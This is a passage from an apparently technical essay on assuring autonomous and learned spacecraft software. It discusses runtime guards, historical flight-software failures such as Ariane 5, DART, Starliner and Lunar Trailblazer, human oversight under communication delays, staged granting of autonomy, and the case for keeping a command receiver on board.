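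These checks are evidence that the design is consistent, but not that it would protect a satellite. The project has no hardware results yet, and the main demonstration is a single worked example. The satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow when the learned model issues a request to search an image for wildfires. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts, while the existing load and the image search would together use 4.22. The guard postpones the search by six minutes, to what the paper calls the post-eclipse window.

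But six minutes later, the satellite would have been in shadow for about three minutes, with no solar power. Even the promised recovery to just over 4.5 watts might not be enough, because the search needs 4.72 watts to leave a half-watt margin. Read literally, the power check would also fail for every command during every eclipse, when the panels produce nothing and the battery is supposed to supply the load. The formulas are simple enough for a reviewer to notice these mistakes in minutes, which is a good argument for simple guards. The mistakes also show that a guard can pass automated checks and still have the wrong rules.

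Barma and colleagues prove that the time to check a command grows in proportion to the number of rules and does not depend on the size of the learned model, but their proof covers only the comparisons. To measure the model's uncertainty, the satellite has to run the model 20 times, which takes longer for a larger model. The uncertainty check is also weaker protection than the battery limit, because it relies on an uncertainty estimate from the model itself.

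### Results from tests

Most published evidence on guards for learned spacecraft controllers comes from simulation or ground tests. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) notes that researchers have put filters around learned controllers for docking and inspection. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested the combination on drones. Hobbs and colleagues have flown a learned controller, but they leave its guard's results to a later paper.

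Some of the clearest figures are for guards around very simple controllers. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, the spacecraft with the cooling thrusters flies among obstacles near another satellite. The guarded controller does nothing, so the spacecraft drifts until the guard intervenes. The spacecraft avoided every collision in the simulations, and the guard took an average of 0.19 milliseconds per decision. A flight processor might be slower, but a control cycle of, say, a tenth of a second leaves plenty of time.

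Hobbs, Mote and colleagues simulated two switching guards and two filters with a more aggressive controller, which constantly commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. All four confined the vehicle to similar regions, though the filters were slightly more conservative. One switching guard left so little margin that its predicted escape path crossed the limit, and they suggest adding a buffer.

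In theory, the guard keeps the spacecraft safe whether the controller is passive, hostile or learned. However, a learned controller might reach the guard's limits so often that the spacecraft never finishes its task, so tests should count successful dockings as well as collisions. The handbook suggests training the model to stay away from these limits by penalising it more as it gets closer to them.

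A guard also adds cost and more parts that can fail. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against one when a simple controller would meet the requirements or when engineers can check the main controller exhaustively. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* describes another way to avoid a guard. Engineers on the ground use a learned model to search for a controller, and accept only one with an exact mathematical certificate of safety. The spacecraft flies the certified controller without the learned model. This approach seems preferable for any task that such a controller can do well enough.

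### Too tight or too loose

A guard must block dangerous commands without stopping the software from doing its job. Even a correctly calculated guard can restrict the software more than conditions require. Suppose an unknown force could push the docking spacecraft towards the station at up to 0.002 metres per second squared. That leaves only 0.008 metres per second squared of guaranteed braking, so the speed limit at 50 metres falls from 1 metre per second to 0.89. The lower limit applies even when the force is absent. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, accept this kind of restriction but design the controller around it. They prove that their spacecraft stays safe and docks within a finite time, provided the disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.

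False alarms add up over a long approach. If a guard checks the spacecraft once a second for an hour, and each check has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, about 30% of approaches will end in an unnecessary retreat, which uses fuel.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to switch the guard off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the timing. The system would intervene with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

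### Faulty sensors shared with the guarded software

A guard with perfect logic can still fail if its information is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter which uses the same corrupted camera images or map as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. DART, a NASA spacecraft, failed this way in 2005 when it collided with the satellite it was approaching. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, its collision avoidance software relied on the same navigation data as its guidance system. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, but its navigation system estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

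The docking guard described earlier would not have helped, because a retreating spacecraft never exceeds the speed limit. The guard needs measurements that do not pass through the software it guards, ideally from a different kind of sensor. For category B functions, the handbook also advises designers to limit shared power supplies, memory and data connections.

Engineers must also be careful about how they allow for sensor errors. Navigation software usually reports its own uncertainty, but *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* cautions that this is not the firm bound that a guard's proof requires. If the software reports an error of 2 metres, larger errors may be rare but possible. If the software makes a mistake, the reported uncertainty can be wrong as well.

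### Unsafe transitions and landings

According to the handbook, a spacecraft may pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe one. Suppose a telescope points 60 degrees to one side of the Sun, and its safe orientation is 60 degrees to the other side. Both orientations are harmless, but the direct turn between them would sweep the telescope across the Sun. A guard must therefore check the whole manoeuvre, as in the third step of the switching guard, not just its end point.

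A guard should sometimes do nothing, because a sudden avoidance manoeuvre could damage two docked spacecraft. Auto GCAS stays inactive during in-flight refuelling for the same reason. Guards can also conflict. One aircraft design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both problems, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

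Landing is the hardest case, and Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing. At some point in its descent, a lander no longer has enough fuel to climb back to orbit. After that, it can be safe only on the ground, so the backup has to be able to land it.

Suppose the backup needs 40 seconds' worth of fuel to land. The guard must hand over control before the supply drops below that, even if the complex software is about to reach a better site. The backup then has to land on whatever is within reach, which may be a field of boulders. A backup that can recognise boulders and steer around them is no longer a small program. This makes the argument for guards much weaker, because it relied on checking something simpler than the software that does the task. Extra fuel can shorten the phase in which the lander is too low to climb away, but cannot eliminate it.

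## What flight failures and successes show

Each of the four positions implies something about how flight software fails. If simplicity matters most, the worst failures should come from programs that nobody fully understood. If verifiability matters most, they should come from software that did not meet its written requirements. If predictability matters most, they should come from situations that repeatedly surprised people. If a guard matters most, they should be failures in which a small independent check could have blocked the fatal command. The flight record is long enough to test these expectations, at least roughly.

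### NASA's catalogue of software incidents

Two NASA teams spent two years collecting cases, going back to 1962, in which software or automation behaved unexpectedly. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, described 47 of them, and Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* extended the list to 55 incidents through 2023. To qualify, an incident had to result in deaths, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a serious close call. The teams also had to judge, in hindsight, that different software might have led to a better outcome. Software did not have to be the root cause, and Prokop points out that in every case the software arguably ran exactly as its programmers had written it.

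Of the 55 incidents, 31 involved spacecraft. The rest involved rockets, aircraft, missiles, medical devices and commercial systems such as Facebook's data centres.

| Question about each incident | Yes, of 47 | Yes, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output, rather than none? | 41 (87%) | 47 (85%) |
| Could extra code have prevented it? | 17 (36%) | 22 (40%) |
| Was it beyond what the project could reasonably have foreseen? | 9 (19%) | 9 (16%) |
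| Would a reboot have cured it? | 4 (9%) | 4 (7%) |
| Was it an ordinary programming mistake? | Not assessed | 10 (18%) |

(The abstract of the first paper puts missing code at 30%, but its own table lists 17 cases.)

A computer that stops producing output is fairly easy to deal with, because a simple timer can detect the silence and restart it. Wrong output is harder to detect, and a restart almost never fixes it. The only exception among the 47 wrong-output cases was a Patriot missile battery in 1991, whose clock error grew for as long as the system stayed on. After 100 hours the error was about 0.34 seconds, long enough for an incoming missile to travel about 570 metres.

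The figure for missing code counts against putting verifiability first. NASA's *Understanding Risk, Artificial Intelligence, and Improving Software Quality* acknowledges that even fully tested software can fail because code is missing. In 2015, for example, a Dragon cargo capsule survived its rocket's break-up but hit the ocean without parachutes because its software did not allow them to open in that situation. Still, whether extra code could have prevented a failure is a broad test, since with hindsight a few more lines could prevent almost any failure. Extra code also makes the software more complicated.

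Unforeseeable problems are rarer on spacecraft than the overall figure suggests. Of the nine incidents, five involved aircraft, three involved rockets and only one involved a spacecraft. That was Gemini 3, which landed 84 kilometres short in 1965 because the capsule produced less lift than wind-tunnel tests had indicated. In the other 30 spacecraft incidents, the NASA teams thought the project could reasonably have known about the problem. These judgements are subjective, and most of the spacecraft were following fairly detailed plans. A probe that picks its own targets on an unexplored moon would probably meet more unforeseeable problems.

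The catalogue provides no direct test of the case for simplicity, because the teams did not record each program's size or complexity. But small programs can fail too. Viking 1 had only about 5,000 lines of code, and NASA lost contact with it in 1982 when a command meant to improve battery charging overwrote the data for pointing its antenna. In 2006, NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor after an update wrote to the wrong place in memory and overwrote its pointing data.

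None of the 55 incidents Prokop describes appears to have involved a learned model. NASA uses machine learning in more than 400 projects, mostly for research and science, but says the nature of the methods limits their use in safety-critical flight, so the lack of incidents is not evidence that learned models are safe. The most relevant incidents may be the nine (16%) in which the error was in stored data rather than code, because errors in a neural network would usually be in stored data too. Prokop expects data errors to become more important as software becomes more configurable.

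### Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander, DART and Starliner

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused navigation software from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value that grew with horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit and the navigation computer failed. The backup had identical software and failed too, leaving the rocket with no navigation data.

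The routine was still running only because Ariane 4 had needed it for the first 40 seconds of flight, and Ariane 5 did not need it. Of the failures in the catalogue, this one probably best supports the argument for simplicity, because deleting unnecessary code would have saved the rocket. Rechecking the software against Ariane 4's requirements would not have revealed the error. But engineers knew how fast Ariane 5 was supposed to fly, and simulating that flight with the real navigation computer would have produced the same failure on the ground. Prokop's teams classified the error as wrong code rather than missing code, although adding a few lines to handle an oversized value would also have prevented the failure.

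In 1999, Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt triggered the switches meant to detect the ground. The software should have ignored any signal from before it began checking for touchdown, but the programmers had implemented this incorrectly, so it treated the jolt as a landing and shut down the engines too soon.

A single step to discard old signals, much like the reset missing from the battery routine described earlier, would have been enough. This case favours verification because the intended behaviour was clear, and engineers could have fed the software a false touchdown signal and checked that the engines kept running. A guard could also have prevented the engines from stopping while the lander was well above the surface, but it would have needed a reliable altitude reading, which is not guaranteed. In 2023, the company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander after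 the software rejected altitude data during the descent.

NASA's DART spacecraft, whose collision avoidance and guidance used the same faulty data, had navigation problems well before its collision in 2005. The software restarted navigation whenever the measured and estimated positions differed too much. The two positions never converged because each restart reused the same satellite-navigation data and the software gave too much weight to its own estimate.

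An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the estimate starts 100 metres off, each measurement corrects 1% of the remaining error, and the software restarts if the error is still above 20 metres after 50 measurements. By then the error has fallen only to about 60 metres, so the software restarts. If each restart brings back the original error, the loop never ends. With a correction of 5% per measurement, the error would fall below 20 metres after 32 measurements. DART kept correcting its course throughout, which used up its propellant.

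Each part of DART's design is easy to understand, and the restart looks like a sensible precaution. But a reviewer would have had to predict how the parts behave together when the measurements are slightly wrong, and the obvious way to do that would have been to run simulations with realistic measurement errors. DART is therefore stronger evidence for the value of predictability than for the value of simplicity.

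On its first test flight in 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule had its clock set wrong because it had copied the time from its rocket nearly 11 hours before launch. The error appeared 31 minutes into the flight. The capsule entered the wrong orbit and used so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space Station. While investigating, engineers found other errors that would probably have destroyed the capsule on its return. They corrected these from the ground, and the capsule landed safely.

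NASA concluded that testing had missed the original defects even though they were detectable. This is a strong case for verification and for the rule, suggested after Remote Agent's deadlock, that developers who find one error should search for related ones. Here, such a search during the flight saved the spacecraft.

### The loss of Lunar Trailblazer

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes a more tangled failure. Lockheed Martin built the small probe to map water on the Moon, and NASA lost contact with it on 27 February 2025, the day after launch. The main events were:

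1. The limit for detecting excess voltage was too low, so fault protection responded to a fault that had not happened. It did this four times.
2. The safe-mode software turned the solar panels away from the Sun.
3. Operators corrected the panels' position but not the settings in permanent memory, so each reset turned the panels away again.
4. After resets, the radio came on with the wrong settings. For four hours, operators could detect its signal but could not send commands or receive data.
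5. The radio finally came on correctly after another reset, but the battery ran out within five minutes.

The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of these problems, given enough time. This fits Holzmann's view that space missions usually fail through combinations of minor events. The board accepted six root causes, which point to different properties:

| Root cause | What would probably have prevented it | Property |
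|---|---|---|
| A sign error pointed the panels away from the Sun | A test of the panels with the final flight software | Verifiability |
| The voltage limit was too low | Comparing it with the corrected value that a power specialist had documented | Verifiability |
| The voltage response and safe mode issued conflicting commands | Putting one program in charge of safe mode instead of two, or analysing both together | Simplicity or verifiability |
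| The response to a faulty connection kept resetting the power | A different power unit, since engineers had already seen resets in tests | None of the three |
| The spacecraft reached its limit on reboots | Rehearsing several faults at once | Predictability |
| The radio had the wrong settings after resets | Testing the radio after a power reset | Verifiability |

Engineers came close to finding the sign error. In one test, positive commands turned each panel clockwise, as the interface document required, but the flight software defined the axes the other way round and treated positive angles as anticlockwise. Somebody noticed that the two panels turned in opposite directions but closed the issue with a note that the software allowed for this. The project was not supposed to drop the full pointing test, yet nobody ran it from end to end with the final software. Sign errors are easy to make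 and can go unnoticed for a while. NASA once flew three shuttle missions in a row after someone had adjusted an engine setting in the wrong direction.

Simplicity matters more here than the table suggests. The fault protection was split between a commercial software package and separate command sequences, and Lockheed Martin never examined what happened when the sequences ran at the same time. Operators at JPL and Caltech had a few hours to repair the system, but they had no dictionary of commands, and the board described the software as a "black box" to them.

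The root causes identified also depend on who is interviewed. Lockheed Martin's internal team interviewed only its own staff and named five. NASA's board interviewed more than 50 people and added the radio settings. The board also criticised the schedule, the shortage of experienced engineers and the long vacancies in senior posts. These are causes too, but they are not missing properties of the software. Prokop's scheme gives each incident a single error location, so adding Lunar Trailblazer to the catalogue would mean leaving out most of these causes.

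NASA released the report in response to a freedom of information request, and Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* criticised how the agency had communicated the failure. Lunar Trailblazer was a "class D" mission, which means a cheap mission for which NASA accepts more risk (the class is unrelated to category D in the European standards). Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, says in NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) that this was supposed to mean less precise science, not the loss of the whole $72 million mission. A standard should require evidence such as the pointing test even for cheap missions.

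### When fault protection causes the failure

Fault protection is a kind of guard, so failures like Lunar Trailblazer's are a warning to people who want to rely on guards. Another such failure occurred in autumn 2026. Starfish Space had built a small satellite, Otter, to inspect dead satellites for NASA. The mission was worth $15 million, according to Boyle's *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission* (2026). The company made contact after the launch on 1 October but lost it while preparing the satellite for work. According to MeteoWeb's *Addio al satellite Otter* (2026), the fault protection was wrongly keeping the radio off.

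Operators could not correct the error because they needed the radio to do it. A separate timer that turned the radio on after perhaps two days without contact might have saved Otter, if the satellite had power. The missing property is harder to identify, because this explanation identifies the system that failed but not the mistake in it. The mistake may have been in the rule itself or in how it was programmed.

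The fail-safe on the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi failed for a different reason. In 2016, after a star tracker failed, Hitomi's software miscalculated the telescope's orientation and fired thrusters in a direction that made it spin faster. The fail-safe should have stopped the spin, but it also had the wrong orientation. Operators then sent a faulty command to start safe mode, which made the spin worse. As with DART, the fail-safe would have needed its own source of information to work.

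Prokop's findings suggest that a guard also needs its own requirements and tests. None of the 55 incidents came from a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool, so writing a backup in another language would give little protection against the usual errors. But a team that starts from separately written requirements may think of situations the first team missed.

These cases make guards look worse than they are, because when fault protection works, the result is usually a short interruption that few people study. The BepiColombo probe is a recent exception. On 21 November 2026, a software problem cut short the engine burn meant to put it into orbit around Mercury. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the probe achieved only about 77% of the planned change in velocity. Controllers found it in safe mode, but it had still entered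 orbit. The mission had planned many burns, which gave it a margin that Mars Polar Lander lacked when its engines stopped early. The release of BepiColombo's two science orbiters remained on schedule.

### Perseverance's driving and AEGIS's targets

The Perseverance rover is one of the best examples of successful autonomy. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav software evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Mars year (about 687 Earth days), or about 15.6 kilometres. The previous record was 2.4 kilometres, which the Opportunity rover took 14 years to reach. Perseverance's share had risen to about 90% by its 1,312th Martian day, compared with 6.2% for Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

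These percentages measure how much of the driving relied on the software, not how often its decisions were right. People still plan the general route. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the rover found its own way through a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed.

The rover's survival over those 15.6 kilometres is only limited evidence of safety. If fatal errors happen at a constant rate per kilometre, the same reasoning as for clean test runs rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ 15.6, or about one every five kilometres. The belief that AutoNav is much safer than that comes from knowing how it works, from tests on Earth and from the rover's ability to stop when it cannot find a safe path.

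AEGIS, the targeting software on Curiosity, chooses rocks for ChemCam, a laser instrument. It finds geological features in the rover's images, ranks them and points the instrument at its choice. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports that AEGIS had over 93% success in target selection. More precisely, Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, found that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, it picked the material that scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time. The expected rate without intelligent targeting was about 24%.

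This is a big improvement, with about 7 misses in 100 instead of 76. It is also a good answer to the worry that nobody can specify a scientifically valuable target, since the scientists described what they wanted well enough for software to find it. But the misses did little harm, because every observation still produced useful geochemical data. A landing system that was right 93% of the time would lose about one spacecraft in 14. According to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*, scientists also still chose most of ChemCam's targets in 2016, and AEGIS gave them a head start at places the rover had only just reached.

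Neither record shows which property made the software successful. To find out, researchers would need to compare failures with similar missions that went well, but Prokop's catalogue contains only incidents. Successful spacecraft also lack code for some situations, but those situations may never have come up. People on the ground also contributed to the successes. According to *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, ground crews have supervised every autonomous space mission so far, and engineers designed nearly all of these missions so that people could intervene.

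## Human oversight when the spacecraft is out of reach

The further a spacecraft travels, the less people on the ground can do for it. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* puts the communication delay at one or two seconds in low Earth orbit, several seconds each way at the Moon and up to 22 minutes each way at Mars. A Mars mission can also lose contact altogether for up to 21 days, and a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would lose it for 42 hours at a time.

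Infrequent command sessions and slow radio links often cause longer delays than the signal's travel time. Operators usually send commands to Mars rovers only once every one to three days. Perseverance receives direct commands at 160 to 600 bits per second through its main antenna and at 10 bits per second through its simplest one. Sending a replacement for the small thruster-control network described earlier, which has 5,699 numbers of 32 bits each, would take between 5 and 19 minutes through the main antenna. Through the simplest antenna it would take about five hours, which is longer than a spacecraft with a failing battery might last.

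### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

People can still supervise a distant spacecraft by approving each action, by watching and vetoing, or by setting limits in advance. They can also mix these methods within one task. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* describes a scale for crewed deep-space vehicles that rates autonomy from 0 to 5 separately for perceiving, analysing, deciding and acting. A rover could therefore find interesting rocks by itself but wait for permission to drill into one.

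Approval is slow. If a rover at Mars's greatest distance from Earth needs permission for 20 decisions in a row, signal travel alone takes nearly 15 hours. If operators send commands only every three days, the 20 decisions take two months. Operators can save time by approving a whole day's plan at once, but they must do so before anyone has seen what the rover will encounter on the way.

Predictability matters most for approval. An operator needs to foresee what will happen when the rover follows a route, including how far the wheels might slip. The operator can judge a route drawn on a map without knowing whether a neural network or a ten-line formula produced it.

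A veto is useful only if it arrives in time. The spacecraft has to announce what it intends to do, the announcement has to reach Earth, somebody has to decide, and the answer has to travel back. If the decision takes ten minutes, the spacecraft must wait at least this long before acting:

| Location | One-way delay | Shortest useful wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 1–2 seconds | About 10 minutes |
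| Moon | Several seconds | About 10 minutes |
| Mars, at its furthest | 22 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Europa | 45 minutes | 100 minutes |

A rover can wait 54 minutes before driving round a rock, but a lander cannot wait that long to fire its engines.

Approval and veto differ mainly in what the software does when it receives no message from operators. During a 21-day blackout, a rover that needs approval would stop, while a rover that acts unless vetoed would carry on unsupervised. A standard should require suppliers to state, for each function, what the spacecraft will do when contact is lost.

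When people set limits in advance, verifiability matters most, because nobody can step in if the software crosses one. A runtime guard can enforce the limits, but engineers then have to verify the guard. Operators must also be able to predict the spacecraft's surroundings to some extent, or they will set the limits in the wrong place.

Simplicity helps most after something has gone wrong. When operators have only hours to repair unfamiliar software, as Lunar Trailblazer's did, a design they can understand quickly is more useful than a proof about some other part of the program.

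### Does less oversight call for more verification?

It seems obvious that software needs more checking when fewer people are watching it. A simple calculation supports this, with an important condition.

Suppose a mission can tolerate one harmful action in 10,000. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions the software proposes, the software may propose one in 1,000. By the rule for clean test runs, engineers need 3,000 runs without a failure to support that rate. Without review, they need 30,000.

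This holds only if the reviewers catch 90% of errors. If their veto arrives too late, if they approve everything out of habit, or if they rely on the same faulty navigation data as the software, they catch none, and the software needs the full 30,000 runs. The amount of verification should therefore depend on how many errors people would stop in time. A supplier who wants credit for human oversight should have to measure this, for example by slipping dangerous plans into rehearsals and counting how many the operators reject.

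How much verification software needs also depends on the harm an error could do. AEGIS picks rocks without human approval, yet it needs less verification than a landing system that people watch closely, because a poor choice of rock does little harm and watching does not help much during a landing.

### Crewed spacecraft

Under NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, any function whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to run without communication with Earth. According to the guidance, designers should also consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated and the spacecraft must be able to make itself safe without anyone's help.

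NASA combines the spacecraft's autonomy with extensive verification. Projects should have independent specialists check the software, and NASA's usual coverage rule for safety-critical components applies unless developers can justify less coverage. The flight operations team should take part in simulations, and the user manual should explain how the system recovers from each fault. The simulations and the manual also make the software more predictable to the people who operate it.

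One of the tasks is for assurance staff to confirm that the software can handle "all nominal and off-nominal scenarios" without human intervention. Taken literally, this is impossible, because no project can test every combination of conditions. A realistic version would cover every scenario that the hazard analysis identifies.

Under NPR 8705.2B, the 2008 version of NASA's human-rating requirements, the crew must also be able to manually override higher-level automation, such as an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. Similarly, only the space station's crew could override the automatic control of Europe's ATV cargo ship.

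The software has to act when the crew cannot and give way when the crew can. These requirements are compatible but difficult to design for, because the software may not be able to tell whether the crew is fit to decide. Astronauts who are short of oxygen can still press buttons. One partial solution is for the software to announce an emergency action and give the crew, say, 30 seconds to veto it. An unconscious crew will not answer, so the software goes ahead. This works for a slow leak but not for a collision ten seconds away, and it does not stop a confused astronaut from vetoing the right action.

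### Trusting too much and too little

Even good software is dangerous if people rely on it for the wrong things. To help prevent this, Hobbs and colleagues proposed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels (STAR-L) in 2023. STAR-L is a grid with two scales, each from 1 to 9. One measures how mature the technology is, from laboratory work to routine operation. The other measures how much confidence users, operators and developers can reasonably place in it.

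A system's technology level and trust level should rise at about the same rate. People may give an immature system a critical task if trust rises faster than the technology matures, or leave a good system unused if trust lags behind. For example, a navigation program at technology level 3 and trust level 8 would be in the over-trust corner of the grid.

A good record can lead people to trust a system too much. Most people would feel comfortable with a docking system that had worked perfectly 100 times, but that record is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, there would be a 78% chance of at least one failure in the next 50 dockings.

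Frequent false alarms can have the same effect. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and operators veto 90% of the dangerous plans and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans, they would veto about 209, of which only 9 would be dangerous. A manager who sees about 22 needless vetoes for each justified one might well tell the operators to stop interfering.

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* treats under-trust mainly as a waste of resources, but the consequences seem more serious for spacecraft. When another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre led to a close approach, Starlink had only hours to respond. If an operator had insisted on approving every manoeuvre, both satellites could have been lost.

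A weakness of any trust scale is that people can rate a system by how comfortable they feel with it instead of by the evidence. Stakeholders may trust a system because its makers are persuasive, or distrust it because they dislike neural networks. The word "reasonably" in the definition of the trust scale therefore matters. If a standard uses STAR-L, each trust level should require specific test results.

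### Approval in stages

The usual way to build justified trust is to give software authority gradually. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* proposes doing this on the Moon by dividing deployment into phases and using measures of success to decide when a system may move to the next one. The paper applies the method to a planned construction mission that will work with containers of lunar soil. It draws on five case studies: self-driving cars, AI in aviation, space station operations, satellite rendezvous and Mars rovers.

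Waymo tests its self-driving cars in simulation, then on closed tracks, then on public roads with a safety driver, and finally with only passengers on board. It repeats simulation and track tests for every new software release. When a car meets a situation that nobody had modelled, engineers add it to the simulations. Waymo argues that it has tested the dangerous types of situation thoroughly and that its cars crash less often than attentive human drivers in the same areas, but it does not claim to have covered every situation.

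Space missions can copy the stages more easily than they can gather comparable statistics. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with no human driver, nearly six million times the distance that Perseverance covered with its own navigation software in its first Mars year. There are also no human drivers on the Moon to compare a rover with.

Aviation regulators are expanding the use of AI in stages, based on how independently it acts and how serious its failures could be. Europe's aviation safety agency has published guidance for AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not yet for AI that acts independently. It also initially excludes learned models from functions in the two most serious failure categories. This is sensible because the software can gain authority over harmless tasks first. A similar approach could work on the Moon, where the first robots will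 probably work alone and a failure would endanger only the robot. Later robots will work near habitats and astronauts.

For a robot that digs lunar soil, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | How it works | Evidence needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | People control the robot, and engineers record what the software would have done | 300 proposals, none of them dangerous |
| Approval | The software proposes each action and waits | 300 actions with results inside the forecast range |
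| Veto | The software acts after ten minutes unless somebody objects | 3,000 actions, with no veto that proved necessary |
| Limits | The software acts freely within fixed limits | The robot returns to an earlier stage if engineers retrain the model |

With 95% confidence, 300 results without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. At one action every ten minutes, a veto stage of 3,000 actions would take about three weeks of continuous work. That is practical on the Moon, but at Mars, with a 54-minute wait for each action, it would take nearly four months.

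Human intervention makes the record harder to interpret. If a nervous operator stops the robot, nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. Until engineers replay the situation in simulation, counting the intervention as a failure is safest. The record also covers only the conditions the robot has met, so three weeks of digging in sunlight are weak evidence of how it will dig in shadow.

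### EraDrive's software on Starling

NASA's Starling satellites, which have already coordinated a manoeuvre with Starlink, are a good place to try staged approval, because operators can reach them quickly whenever a ground antenna is in view.

EraDrive, a company that grew out of Stanford University, first used its software on Starling for navigation. NASA says the experiment combined the software with Starling's cameras and an onboard catalogue of known satellites so that the spacecraft could find their position without GPS. According to *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*, the catalogue held about 20,000 objects, and the software identified some of them in the cameras' pictures and used them to work out Starling's orbit.

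Faleti (2026) reports in *EraDrive Cleared to Test Autonomous Spacecraft Manoeuvring Software on NASA’s Starling Mission* that EraDrive received clearance in October 2026 to test autonomous manoeuvring software on the mission's satellites. A wrong position calculated in a navigation experiment gives engineers a bad data point, but a satellite that manoeuvres on the basis of that position may move into another satellite's path. The same calculation can therefore need much stronger evidence once it controls the thrusters.

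The time for testing may be short. According to a contract notice published by FedOps, EraDrive's development and in-orbit testing work ends on 20 January 2027, 12 weeks after the report of the clearance, because of the expected end of the Starling mission. But NASA has since extended the mission until at least 2028, so there would be time for more tests if the agency also extends the contract.

### AstroForge's plan to fly without commands

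AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly a model called Solo on its DeepSpace-2 spacecraft in shadow mode, with no authority over the vehicle. In June 2026, the company gave the launch date as late 2026. The next spacecraft, Autonomy-1, is due to fly in 2027 with Solo in charge. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that Autonomy-1 is meant to complete its whole mission after separating from the rocket without any commands from the ground. Communication would go only from the spacecraft to Earth, so Autonomy-1 may not carry a command receiver.

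Shadow mode is a sensible start, but Solo's decisions will not affect DeepSpace-2, so the test leaves out the hardest part, where mistakes build on one another. Suppose Solo would point the spacecraft half a degree further off target with every turn. In shadow mode, the operators' commands keep the spacecraft on course, so each of Solo's decisions starts from a good position and looks nearly right. With Solo in control, the error would reach 10 degrees after 20 turns.

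AstroForge would also skip the approval and veto stages, in which Solo would control the spacecraft while people could still stop it. Even 10,000 flawless decisions in shadow mode would only support the claim that the error rate is below about 0.03% per decision. At that rate, Autonomy-1 could make three errors in another 10,000 decisions, and nobody could correct them.

### Whether to remove the means to intervene

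There are some good reasons to fly a spacecraft without a receiver. A command from Earth can end a mission, as one did for Viking 1. Without a receiver, nobody can send a bad command or hack into the spacecraft by radio. Engineers can also leave out the software that interprets commands, which makes the rest easier to verify.

Cost is probably the most important reason for autonomy. DeepSpace-2's radio is designed to work up to 20 million kilometres from Earth, where a signal's round trip takes just over two minutes. People could easily supervise one spacecraft at that distance, but a company that wants to send dozens to asteroids would need many operators and a lot of time on large antennas. Japan's LEV-2 rover set a small precedent in 2024, when it separated from its lander, moved across the Moon, took pictures and transmitted its data without anyone steering it.

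The counterargument is that people on the ground often correct mistakes that nobody found before launch. They did so during Starliner's first test flight. They did so again at Bennu, where OSIRIS-REx's team changed the spacecraft's guidance method because of surface rocks that verification before launch could not have revealed.

NASA expected Starfish Space's Otter satellite to inspect up to four dead satellites and rocket parts with minimal input from controllers. But with Otter's radio off, controllers could not send the one command that might have saved it. If a spacecraft has no receiver, any software mistake it cannot fix by itself is permanent.

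There may also be a legal obstacle. The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, a treaty, require spacecraft to have devices that can stop their radio transmissions immediately by remote command. A spacecraft that cannot receive commands could not comply.

AstroForge could keep the receiver and still get most of the benefits of removing it. It could announce before launch that any command from the ground will count as a failure of the experiment. If nobody sends one, the flight is just as convincing a demonstration of autonomy. The receiver could also accept only a few authenticated commands, such as "enter safe mode", "restore the previous software" and "stop transmitting". This would prevent most harmful commands, and operators would not have to watch the spacecraft constantly.

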